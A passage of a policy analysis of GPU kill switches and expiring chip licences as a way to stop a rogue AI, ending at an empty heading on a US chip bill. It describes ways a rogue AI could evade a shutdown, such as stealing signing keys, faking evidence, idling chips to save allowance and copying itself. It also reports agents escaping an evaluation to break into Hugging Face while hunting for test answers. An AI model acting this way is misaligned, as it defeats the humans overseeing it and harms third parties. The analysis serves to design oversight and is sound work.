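A kill switch can fail to stop chips when it should, or it can stop chips that should keep running. A shutdown causes the same losses whether or not there was an emergency. Many measures against one kind of failure make the other more likely.

### Who would try to keep the chips running

Ansari sorts possible attackers into three tiers by their resources. The lowest tier consists of companies that want to avoid the cost or inconvenience of licences. They would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. But chipmakers developed those protections for cloud computing, where several customers share a machine, and the protections do little against an owner who tampers with the GPU itself.

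Companies do sometimes cheat on this scale. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. They expect that a company tampering with its chips would involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers.

The middle tier is well-funded non-state groups operating where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment for some physical attacks, but would probably use it only on selected chips. The highest tier is states, which have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. A state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the task.

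Physical attacks scale badly, even for a state, because each chip must be attacked separately. If a laboratory needed one day to unlock a chip, twenty laboratories would need 500 days to unlock 10,000, not counting any they ruined. A design weakness, by contrast, is present in every chip made from that design. Ansari therefore considers a compromised design, packaging plant or factory the more serious threat from states, since one act of sabotage could affect a whole production run.

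An international agreement makes such sabotage harder to rule out, because the states the switch is supposed to restrain may insist on helping to design it. They could then steer the work towards weaknesses that only they know about. Petrie and Aarne think it may be very difficult to be confident that a design has no such weaknesses.

A rogue AI doesn't fit neatly into any tier. It would probably start with software attacks, which can spread to many chips at little extra cost. With enough money, it could hire people to tamper with hardware. Whether it needs to avoid detection also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care who knows. Most companies fall into the first two groups, but an AI that the authorities were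 already trying to shut down would have little reason to hide its tampering.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips

Nobody can alter a tamper-proof chip to get around its restrictions. Someone can alter a tamper-evident chip, but the attack leaves traces that an inspector can find. Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence, because perfect protection is unrealistic. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material. The protection has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and make cheating by states detectable.

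Inspections work well against large-scale tampering. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. If the owner has altered 10,000 and every alteration is visible, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> = 99.5%

If the owner has altered only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 5%. The owner could also report a few altered chips as lost. 100 chips could probably still run several copies of a finished model.

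Tamper evidence has a more basic weakness for an emergency stop because it reveals an attack only after it has happened. This is acceptable for catching a state that breaks a treaty, but a rogue AI could do its damage long before the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but not for controlling what they will do. For control, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker gets through.

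### The limiter that miners defeated

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict GPUs against their owners' wishes. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes a limiter that NVIDIA introduced in February 2021, which halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Graphics cards were scarce, and NVIDIA wanted miners to leave more of them for gamers. A spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

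About a month later, NVIDIA released a test driver that accidentally removed the mining limit on some computers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

NVIDIA extended the mining limiter to more cards, and miners kept trying to defeat it. One mining program got limited cards to about 70% of their full mining rate. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock for some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that the unlock was confirmed to work on the RTX 3080 Ti but had mixed results on other cards. It also mentioned a hacking group that threatened to publish a bypass unless NVIDIA met its demands,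 and fake unlocking programs that installed malicious software.

Ethereum stopped using GPUs for mining in September 2022, which made NVIDIA's hashrate limiter pointless. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that NVIDIA dropped the limiter from its driver the next month without mentioning the change in the release notes. PC Gamer tested the new driver on its own card for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

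This is evidence against a kill switch in firmware, but weaker evidence against one built from thousands of security blocks in the circuit. The limiter had to tell mining from games, which is harder than checking a licence. It also held back many miners for more than a year, and a similar delay would be a partial success for export controls. For an emergency stop, the accidental driver is more worrying, because the manufacturer defeated its own restriction by mistake and couldn't recall the software afterwards.

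### Stolen and lost keys

A thief who copied the authority's private signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the switch would no longer work on any chip that accepted them. If someone destroyed every copy of the key instead, nobody could issue licences, and the chips would stop as their allowances ran out. In Petrie's main design the stop would be permanent, even though the lock is supposed to be reversible, because the matching public key is part of the circuit and the authority could not give the chips a new one.

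To guard against key loss, Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, inside certified security devices and behind physical access controls. Each backup makes loss less likely but gives thieves another copy to steal.

Electricity companies faced a similar problem with smart meters, which can cut off a home's supply remotely. When Britain was planning to replace 47 million meters, the energy companies wanted this function for customers who didn't pay their bills, according to Anderson's *Who controls the off switch?* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2010). Anderson describes an attacker who takes over the control centre, tells every meter to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' keys so that the company can't turn them back on. Electricians would have to bypass millions of meters by hand, and replacing them would take years. The attacker could be a hostile state,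 a terrorist group, a criminal demanding a ransom or a former employee. A software fault could have the same effect.

Anderson discusses several remedies, including backup keys, control shared between several parties, a limit on how many meters one party can take over in a day, and a local override for the customer. He also points out that a key for rescuing meters from an attacker can be used to take them over. The same would apply to a backup key for GPUs. A backup key would also be hard to use after a theft, because Petrie's main blocks have no permanent memory, so an instruction to reject the stolen key would be erased when the block next lost power.

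Most of the other remedies delay the shutdown, but an emergency stop has to be fast. If the authority could stop only a million chips a day, a thief would do less damage, but shutting down 50 million would take 50 days. Prepayment electricity meters often have a button that releases a small reserve when the credit runs out. A similar reserve could keep a hospital's GPUs running for a few hours after a mistaken shutdown, but a rogue AI would use it too.

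### Outages and false alarms

A network failure can stop chips even if nobody attacks the keys. Suppose licences last three days and each chip renews its licence only when it expires. If the expiry times are evenly spread, a one-day outage would stop a third of the chips. If every chip instead renewed daily, each would have at least two days left when the outage began, so no licence would expire during it.

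Restarts are harder to plan for, because the allowance in Petrie's blocks returns to zero when the chip loses power. Hardware in large clusters fails often. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, nearly nine times a day, according to Petrie and Aarne. If a machine had to be turned off for repair during a licensing outage, its chips could not rejoin the run afterwards. The run would need spare machines that were already licensed, or it might stop within hours, even though most of its chips still had valid licences.

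Tamper sensors could also raise false alarms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a low rate per chip can cause trouble in a cluster of thousands. However, operators already seem to tolerate many interruptions. At the rate in Llama 3's training, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about 3,150 a year. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, the sensors would add 16 interruptions. The operator would hardly notice these, but it would have to replace 16 chips if each alarm destroyed one.

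This assumes the alarms are independent. A software fault, or a voltage disturbance that reached every rack in a building, could set off thousands of sensors at once. To estimate the chance of that, engineers would have to test whole clusters rather than one chip at a time, and study how the sensors, power supply and software might fail together.

### When the attacker wants the chips to stop

A hostile state could use the switch to disable a rival's data centres at the start of a war, but it might prefer subtler sabotage. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a weakness that introduces occasional errors into the calculations, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The victim would notice a total shutdown, but it might blame these errors on its own software for months.

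A rogue AI could also use the switch against its operators. An escaped OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and a more capable one could plausibly try to break into a licensing service. With the signing keys, it could license its own chips and refuse licences to everyone else. If it was already running on chips without a switch, it could also destroy the keys. The shutdown would then disable many of the computers that defenders were using to find the AI, while the AI kept running. Threatening to do this might make the operators hesitate.

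The AI might not need the keys if it could persuade the authority to order a shutdown, either by faking evidence of a different rogue AI or by making harmless systems look dangerous. Better protection for the keys would not prevent this, because the people who held them would be using them as intended.

### NVIDIA's case against the switch

In August 2025, partly in answer to Chinese suspicions that its chips already contained a kill switch, NVIDIA published its case against kill switches, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Security engineers normally use several layers of protection so that no single fault can bring down a whole system. A kill switch creates such a weakness by putting the same stopping mechanism in every GPU, under the control of someone other than the user. Anyone who captures that control can stop all the chips, however well their owners have protected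 them.

Hardware flaws are also much harder to fix than software flaws. A flaw in a switch built into the circuit might remain until owners replaced their chips. NVIDIA's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic-management systems and self-driving cars, so an attack on the switch could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked to remove the danger, whereas a kill switch would require chipmakers to add a security risk deliberately.

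NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip, and the government's built-in access made users trust it less. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips that customers trust, but that doesn't make its security argument wrong. The argument is also consistent with what Anderson, who had no comparable commercial interest, concluded about off switches in electricity supply.

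Some of the objection applies only to certain designs. NVIDIA writes about secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge, whereas the licensing proposals would be public. Petrie and Aarne want an open design that outsiders can inspect for hidden access. Limiting the switch to data-centre chips would also leave out most scanners and cars. Neither an open design nor this limit removes the single point of failure. To address that, Petrie proposes quorum control, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days.

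Quorum control requires several independent parties to sign before a licence is valid, and requiring a majority is much safer than requiring all of them. Suppose there are five parties, each with a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it. If any three can issue a licence, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 1 in 100,000 a year, and so is the chance that too many keys are lost for anyone to issue licences. If all five must sign, theft becomes almost impossible, but there is a nearly 5% chance each year that at least one key is lost and the chips stop.

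These odds hold only if the parties are independent. If all five used the same model of security device, one flaw might expose every key. The AI would also have fewer organisations to break into than the number of signatures suggests if the parties shared a cloud provider.

Separate keys limit the damage from a single theft or loss. With 20 equal batches, each key would control 5% of the chips. There would be 20 keys to protect instead of one, so if each were as likely to go missing as a single key would be, the average loss over many years would stay the same. But a disaster affecting every chip at once would be much less likely, which addresses NVIDIA's worry about mass outages. Separate keys help less against a rogue AI, because 5% of 50 million H100-equivalents is still 2.5 million, more than enough to run an escaped model.

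Licences that last for days keep chips running through network failures and give people time to discover a malicious shutdown order before it has stopped every chip. An authority could also use that time to correct a mistake, but in a real emergency the AI would have the same time to act.

Petrie's measures answer much of the objection about stolen keys and network failures. They do far less about a design flaw shared by every chip. Mixing several kinds of security block can reduce that risk but not eliminate it. The measures also don't protect owners from an authority that follows all the rules but makes a bad decision. NVIDIA's argument is strongest on these two points, and how much they matter depends on whether the chips can be turned back on.

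### The expected loss from a false firing

The expected yearly loss from false firings is

expected yearly loss = yearly chance of a false firing × value lost each time

Destroying 50 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.1 trillion, including the computing time lost while owners waited for replacements. Locking them for three days, at $1 an hour each, would cost

50 million × 72 hours × $1 = $3.6 billion

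Nobody has the data to estimate how often a switch would fire wrongly, so the probabilities in the table are purely illustrative.

| Yearly chance of a false firing | Destructive switch | Lock reopened after three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 billion | $3.6 million |
| 1% | $11 billion | $36 million |
| 10% | $110 billion | $360 million |

If both switches were equally likely to be used by mistake, the expected cost of the destructive switch would be about 300 times that of the lock. An authority would probably use a lock more readily because it could undo a mistake, but it would have to use the lock wrongly about 300 times as often before the lock became more expensive. The calculation leaves out the harm from interrupted services. Even if that harm raised the cost of a three-day lock tenfold, to $36 billion, destroying the chips would still cost 30 times as much.

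The keys to a lock could also be lost for good, which would cost about as much as destroying the chips. If the chance of losing all the keys were 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss would be $110 million, three times the $36 million from a 1% chance of locking the chips by mistake. Secure backups may therefore deserve more money than measures against short outages.

A destructive switch could still be worth having if it stopped some disasters that a lock would not. At a 1% chance of a false firing, it would have to prevent about $11 billion of harm a year more than the lock does. Suppose the yearly chance of a real emergency is 1%, and in one emergency out of 20 destruction would succeed where a lock failed. The disaster would have to cost more than

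$11 billion / (0.01 × 0.05) = $22 trillion

for the destructive switch to pay. That is roughly a fifth of the world's yearly economic output. People who think a rogue AI could kill a large part of humanity would consider this a low bar, so the expected loss doesn't settle the matter by itself.

The weak point in the case for destruction is its assumption of one emergency in 20. An authority with a lock can stop the chips, then check whether the alarm was real, and destroy the signing keys only if it wants the shutdown to be permanent. A destructive command adds protection mainly if someone has already stolen the keys, or if an attacker would have enough time to break the lock. But anyone who captures the command could do $1.1 trillion of damage before the owners can react.

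Reserving destruction for tampering, as the existing proposals do, is safer because no remote order could then destroy millions of chips. False alarms would still be expensive. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, replacing those chips would cost about $850 million at $17,000 per H100-equivalent. For false alarms to cost less than the $36 million a year from false lockings, the sensors would have to misfire on fewer than about one chip in 24,000 a year.

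## Whether shutting down GPUs would stop a rogue AI in time

Advocates of a worldwide switch want to stop a rogue AI from acting while people remove it. Most don't claim that stopping the chips would itself remove the AI. *Centralized Off-Switch*, an advocacy page from Island Problem, describes an AI that is better at hacking than any human and spreads like a virus, finding new security holes as it goes, and could reach millions of devices. If all AI hardware stopped, defenders would have a chance to remove the AI while that was still manageable.

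This argument is reasonable because, with the GPUs off, the AI's files would stay where they were but the AI could no longer react to what defenders did. Defenders could then delete the files, close the security holes and replace stolen passwords. Expiring licences would also allow a gradual restart, because the authority could license one cleaned data centre at a time. Someone would still have to check each site, since a licence identifies a chip, not the software running on it.

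But defenders would lose their own AI tools too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026, it used an AI model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). During a worldwide stop, the company could have done this only on exempt GPUs, which a rogue AI would have good reason to take over.

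For the stop to work at all, somebody has to notice the danger, work out that an AI is responsible, decide to act and get the stop to the chips. The AI must then have too little computing power left to continue. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only 33% of the time. At 90% each, it would succeed 59% of the time. The delays also add up:

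time to stop = detection + attribution + decision + delivery

### Noticing the danger and deciding to act

Developers and governments don't agree on the warning signs of a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to one. Detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, but a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

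Identifying who is behind an attack can take longer than detecting it. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues had the attribution to AI agents arrive about a week after the attack, and many participants thought that by then the AI might have spread too far for any effective response.

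A worldwide stop would make attribution somewhat easier, because the authority would not need to know which chips the AI was using. It would still need to know that an AI was responsible, since stopping the world's GPUs would do little against human hackers and might help them by disabling defenders' tools.

The authority would then have to decide how much evidence was enough. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a three-day lock on all GPUs had a one-in-three chance of preventing it. The lock would cost about $3.6 billion in lost computing time. On these numbers, it would be worth ordering if the probability that the danger was real was higher than

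$3.6 billion / ($1 trillion × 1/3) = 1.1%

If interrupted services made the lock ten times as expensive, the threshold would be 11%. So for a large enough disaster, officials could be right to act on quite weak evidence, but it's much less clear that they would. They would be accepting a guaranteed loss to prevent a possible one, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

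### The timing of the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how long these steps take. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source. The attack had ended a week earlier, so an authority that waited for this finding would have acted too late, even with a switch that stopped every chip instantly.

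OpenAI connected its own investigation to the attack on Hugging Face partly by chance. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. The attack had moved much faster, with the agents going from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

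OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. It took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began. The weak point in June was the staff's decision, since the monitoring tool had detected the activity and OpenAI already had an ordinary way to stop the run. A switch in the chips would not have changed the staff's judgement.

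OpenAI had stopped the evaluations and begun containment by 20 July, but it took several more days to shut down its own models. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the model family involved. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family still running, and shut that down on 29 July. These later shutdowns were probably less urgent because of the steps already taken by 20 July. But this was a single company stopping models it owned and wanted to stop, so a worldwide authority should expect to miss some too.

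The incident is much weaker evidence on whether a switch in the chip would work, because OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the evaluation. The agents were only trying to find the answers to a test, and an AI trying to survive might hide better. The incident also shows that defenders can sometimes stop an attack without knowing who is behind it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It closed the security holes and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose model was responsible.

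### How long expiring licences take

With a deadman's switch, delivering the stop means waiting for licences to run out. Suppose each licence lasts *L* days, every chip runs constantly, and renewals are spread evenly over time. When the authority stops renewing, the time left on each chip is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L* days. The share of chips still running after *t* days is

1 − *t*/*L*

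On average, a chip therefore stops after *L*/2 days, and the last one stops after *L* days. The table compares several licence lengths with the timing of the Hugging Face attack, which reached administrator access in less than 13 hours and lasted about three days.

| Licence length | Average time to stop | Last chip stops | Still running after 13 hours | Still running after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
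| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 46% | 0% |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 3 days | 82% | 0% |
| 9 days | 4.5 days | 9 days | 94% | 67% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 98% | 90% |

Nine days is the middle of the range for the length of the sample licence in Petrie's firmware design. A nine-day licence would be far too slow to stop an attack like the one in July, even if the authority stopped renewals as soon as the attack began.

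Renewing licences early doesn't remove the trade-off between surviving outages and stopping quickly. If licences last *L* days and chips renew them every *r* days, each chip always has at least *L* − *r* days left. All the chips can survive an outage of that length, but none will stop for that many days after a shutdown decision. No choice of *L* and *r* can avoid this, because chips receive no new licence in either case.

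One partial solution is to shorten the licences when the danger rises. After a serious warning, the authority could issue one-hour licences while it investigated. Once the older licences expired, which would take up to three days if they were three-day licences, it could stop all the chips within an hour. If the warning turned out to be false, it could go back to longer licences without having stopped any chips. The chips would be more vulnerable to outages while the licences were short.

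The calculation also assumes that the chips run constantly. Petrie's designs count clock cycles or operations instead of days, so a chip that runs half the time takes twice as long to use up its allowance. An AI that expected a shutdown could save some of its chips' allowances for later by leaving those chips idle. A licence with a fixed expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that neither its owner nor the AI could change.

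A rogue AI could copy itself many times before its GPUs' licences ran out. A model large enough to fill the fast memory of eight H100s would take up 640 gigabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary for a data centre, would take less than nine minutes. With three-day licences, the average time to stop is 36 hours, in which one machine could send out about 250 copies one after another. Those copies would be useful only if they reached GPUs that could still run them.

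### How much computing power would be left

Even after every licence has expired, some chips will keep running because they have no switch or because someone has disabled it. If *S* is the world's computing power in H100-equivalents, *f* is the share that stays on, and each copy of the AI needs *c* chips, the number of copies that could run is

*f* × *S* / *c*

Suppose there are 20 million H100-equivalents and 5% of them stay on after a shutdown. If each copy of the AI needs 8 to 16 H100-equivalents, the remaining one million could run 62,500 to 125,000 copies.

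The table updates the example to use the about 50 million H100-equivalents that the world will have by the end of 2026. It also includes two groups of chips that a kill switch would probably not shut down.

| Chips that stay on | H100-equivalents | Copies at 16 chips each | Copies at 8 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of 20 million | 1 million | 62,500 | 125,000 |
| 5% of 50 million | 2.5 million | 156,000 | 313,000 |
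| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 41,000 | 83,000 |
| All chips in use at the end of 2026, if only later ones have the switch | 50 million | 3.1 million | 6.3 million |

These are upper limits, because the AI would first have to gain control of the chips, and most would belong to people who were using them for something else and could turn them off. If it controlled 1% of the 2.5 million chips in the second row, it could run about 1,600 to 3,100 copies. But one copy can usually work on many tasks at once, so there could be many more agents than copies.

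To limit the AI to 1,000 copies at eight chips each, the authority would have to shut down 99.98% of the 50 million chips, leaving only 8,000. Each copy will probably need fewer chips over time as developers get the same performance from smaller models. If each copy needed only one chip, 2.5 million remaining chips could run 2.5 million copies.

A worldwide stop would be much better at preventing a rogue AI from training a more capable successor, which takes many chips working together, than at stopping an AI that already had the skills it needed. A few hundred copies of such an AI might be enough to run a cyberattack or pay people to work for it.

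Consumer graphics cards would be awkward for a rogue AI to use. A 640-gigabyte model would need 80 cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each. To produce each token, a word or part of a word, the cards would have to pass their results along in turn. If every step over home internet connections took 20 milliseconds, a token would take 1.6 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 27 minutes. The cards could process other texts while they waited, which would recover some of the lost output but wouldn't make any single answer faster.

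There are many of these cards, though. If the AI broke into 1% of 200 million of them, it would have enough memory for 25,000 slow copies of itself. It could also use a smaller, less capable model that fits on one card and runs at normal speed.

A rogue AI might still be able to run on ordinary processors (CPUs) after its GPUs were shut down. A server with two modern CPUs can have enough memory for the whole model, so it avoids the slow connections between home computers. Its speed is limited mainly by how fast it can read the model from memory, which is roughly 0.9 terabytes a second, compared with about 27 for eight H100s. That would make it about 30 times slower. If it had to read all 640 gigabytes for every token, each token would take about 0.7 seconds. But many current models need to read only a small part of the model for each token. If that part were 5%, the server could produce up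 to 28 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Eight H100s could still handle far more tasks at once, so losing its GPUs would greatly reduce the AI's total output but might not stop it entirely.

Extending the switch to CPUs would put nearly all the world's computers under the same control, including those needed to run hospitals and organise the response. The switch therefore has to work before an AI becomes efficient enough to do without GPUs. An AI could also wait until it no longer needed them. Island Problem concedes that a capable AI might behave well until it could take over with or without a switch.

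### Cutting the power instead

For an AI in a known data centre, cutting the electricity is simpler than using a switch in the chips. It works on chips of any age and needs no new hardware. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is only in data centres. If it has spread widely to personal computers, they are unsure that any technical method would work. For that case, they suggest investigating shutdowns of parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

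Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls as having no technological obstacles, and controls built into chips as lacking even working prototypes. They count chip kill switches as data-centre controls, which seems too generous because Ansari found no working prototype of a kill switch either. But the rating is fair for ordinary methods, such as disconnecting the power or the network.

The authorities would first have to know where the data centres were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

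A register of only large data centres would leave out too many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could work together on a forbidden training run. One such site could run 312 to 625 copies of a rogue AI. They also think it is difficult to monitor everything finished models do, because this requires knowing about every copy. They consider it more promising to use strong security to keep a model inside its data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

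Slowing a rogue AI's spread would also give the authorities more time. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelancing websites. An escaped AI might need all three to rent GPUs, pay for them and get people to do physical work. These checks would be useful long before an emergency and don't require new chips.

Power cuts and chip switches would work better together than alone. Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off, including any that an AI had saved up. A brief power cut would therefore stop the chips at once, however long their licences had left, and the chips would stay off when power returned. Without the switch, the authorities would have to keep the power off until they had cleaned every machine. Backup power would still have to fail or be turned off, so the combination would work best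 if the operator cooperated or the police could enter the building.

### Nuclear pulses, the internet and AI against AI

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that a catastrophic AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and can no longer simply be switched off. It assesses three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and finds that none is likely to be reliable.

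The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. At peak strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, but only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would receive more than 75% of that strength. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

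The data centres might survive the electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and there is no practical way to predict how much equipment would fail. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the nuclear explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks that if the authorities knew which data centres to hit, they would probably do better to cut the power.

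Shutting down the internet would do less damage and could stop copies of the AI from spreading and working together, but it would not remove the AI. One method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all these operators at the same time, and most are probably outside the country.

It might be easier to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which are based in the US. Saved copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

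Physically disconnecting the internet is even harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key cables would disrupt most traffic. But private networks and satellites would keep working, and an AI might find routes through them.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible to use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Others would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative and could themselves get out of control. The search programs could openly use whole data centres, which would give them an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. A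 worldwide GPU shutdown would remove that advantage, so the authorities would have to choose between the shutdown and the search programs, or keep some GPUs running for the search.

Vermeer leaves hardware-based options to future research, so his paper doesn't show how a GPU switch would compare. A reversible lock would be less destructive than a nuclear pulse, and unlike an internet shutdown, it would stop the AI on every chip it reached. The lock also fits his conclusion that countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. However, it would meet his requirement of working at short notice only if manufacturers had installed it years earlier.

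Expiring licences could make an internet shutdown more useful. Cutting connections would slow the AI's spread while the licences ran out and stop new licences from reaching the chips. Keeping essential GPUs on would be difficult, because someone would have to carry new licences to hospitals and emergency services on storage devices. If licences lasted three days, they would have at most three days to reach them all.

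## What chipmakers and governments have accepted and refused

Chipmakers would have to install a kill switch long before an emergency, and NVIDIA, the largest designer, has refused. But since 2025, both NVIDIA and the US Congress have moved much closer to accepting a weaker measure, tracking chips after export without disabling them. The first proposal in Congress combined tracking with a way to disable the chips.

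### From a boot lock to a location check

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, announced plans for a law against chip smuggling. It would have required regulators to write rules for tracking AI chips and stopping them from starting up in places where export rules did not allow them. The start-up lock would have been a weak kill switch in an emergency, because a chip that checks its permission only at start-up keeps running until somebody restarts it.

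The *Chip Security Act*, which Foster went on to co-sponsor, concentrates on tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate version on 8 May 2025, and Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later. Cotton's version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place, went to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

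Cotton's bill could still have made a disabling lock compulsory without another vote in Congress. It required Commerce to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing or locking them. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any mechanism appropriate, the department had to require it within two years.

Huizenga's later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), mostly closes off that route. He offered it in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The list of methods to study no longer mentions changing a chip's functionality, although it still ends with "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. The Secretary "may" require what the study recommends, whereas Cotton's bill used "shall". An exporter could now even replace the location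 check with regular inspections, or with written assurances from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips.

Huizenga's amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only inside a permitted area, which is close to what Foster first proposed. The clause does not forbid the Secretary to require such a mechanism, and another clause preserves the government's other powers under export law. The courts would probably have to decide whether Commerce could use those powers to demand a kill switch.

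Several other limits would make the law a poor basis for an emergency stop. It would not cover chips inside the United States, where most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone, or chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. It would not require physical changes to the hardware for location checks. Manufacturers such as TSMC would have no duties under it unless they also designed the chips.

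The deadlines are long too. If the president signed Huizenga's version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend tracking methods by late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of 2027. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and a requirement based on it could come as late as the end of 2030.

### What the law would cost

In its study of stronger mechanisms, Commerce would have to estimate what each one would cost, how it would affect the chip's performance, what new security holes it might create, and how much someone would have to spend to defeat it on many chips at once. These are the right questions to ask about a kill switch, and the answers would be useful even if Commerce never required one.

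The only official cost estimate so far covers the government's own spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved in committee would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This would pay for the equivalent of ten extra officials at $240,000 a year each.

The office does not estimate what tracking would cost chipmakers, because budget law treats export licences as voluntary and so doesn't count their conditions as costs imposed by the government. The office counts only what companies without a licence would spend answering official questions, which it expects to be below the $214 million threshold for a formal warning. This estimate is therefore not evidence that tracking, let alone a kill switch, would be cheap for NVIDIA.

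### The bill's progress by December 2026

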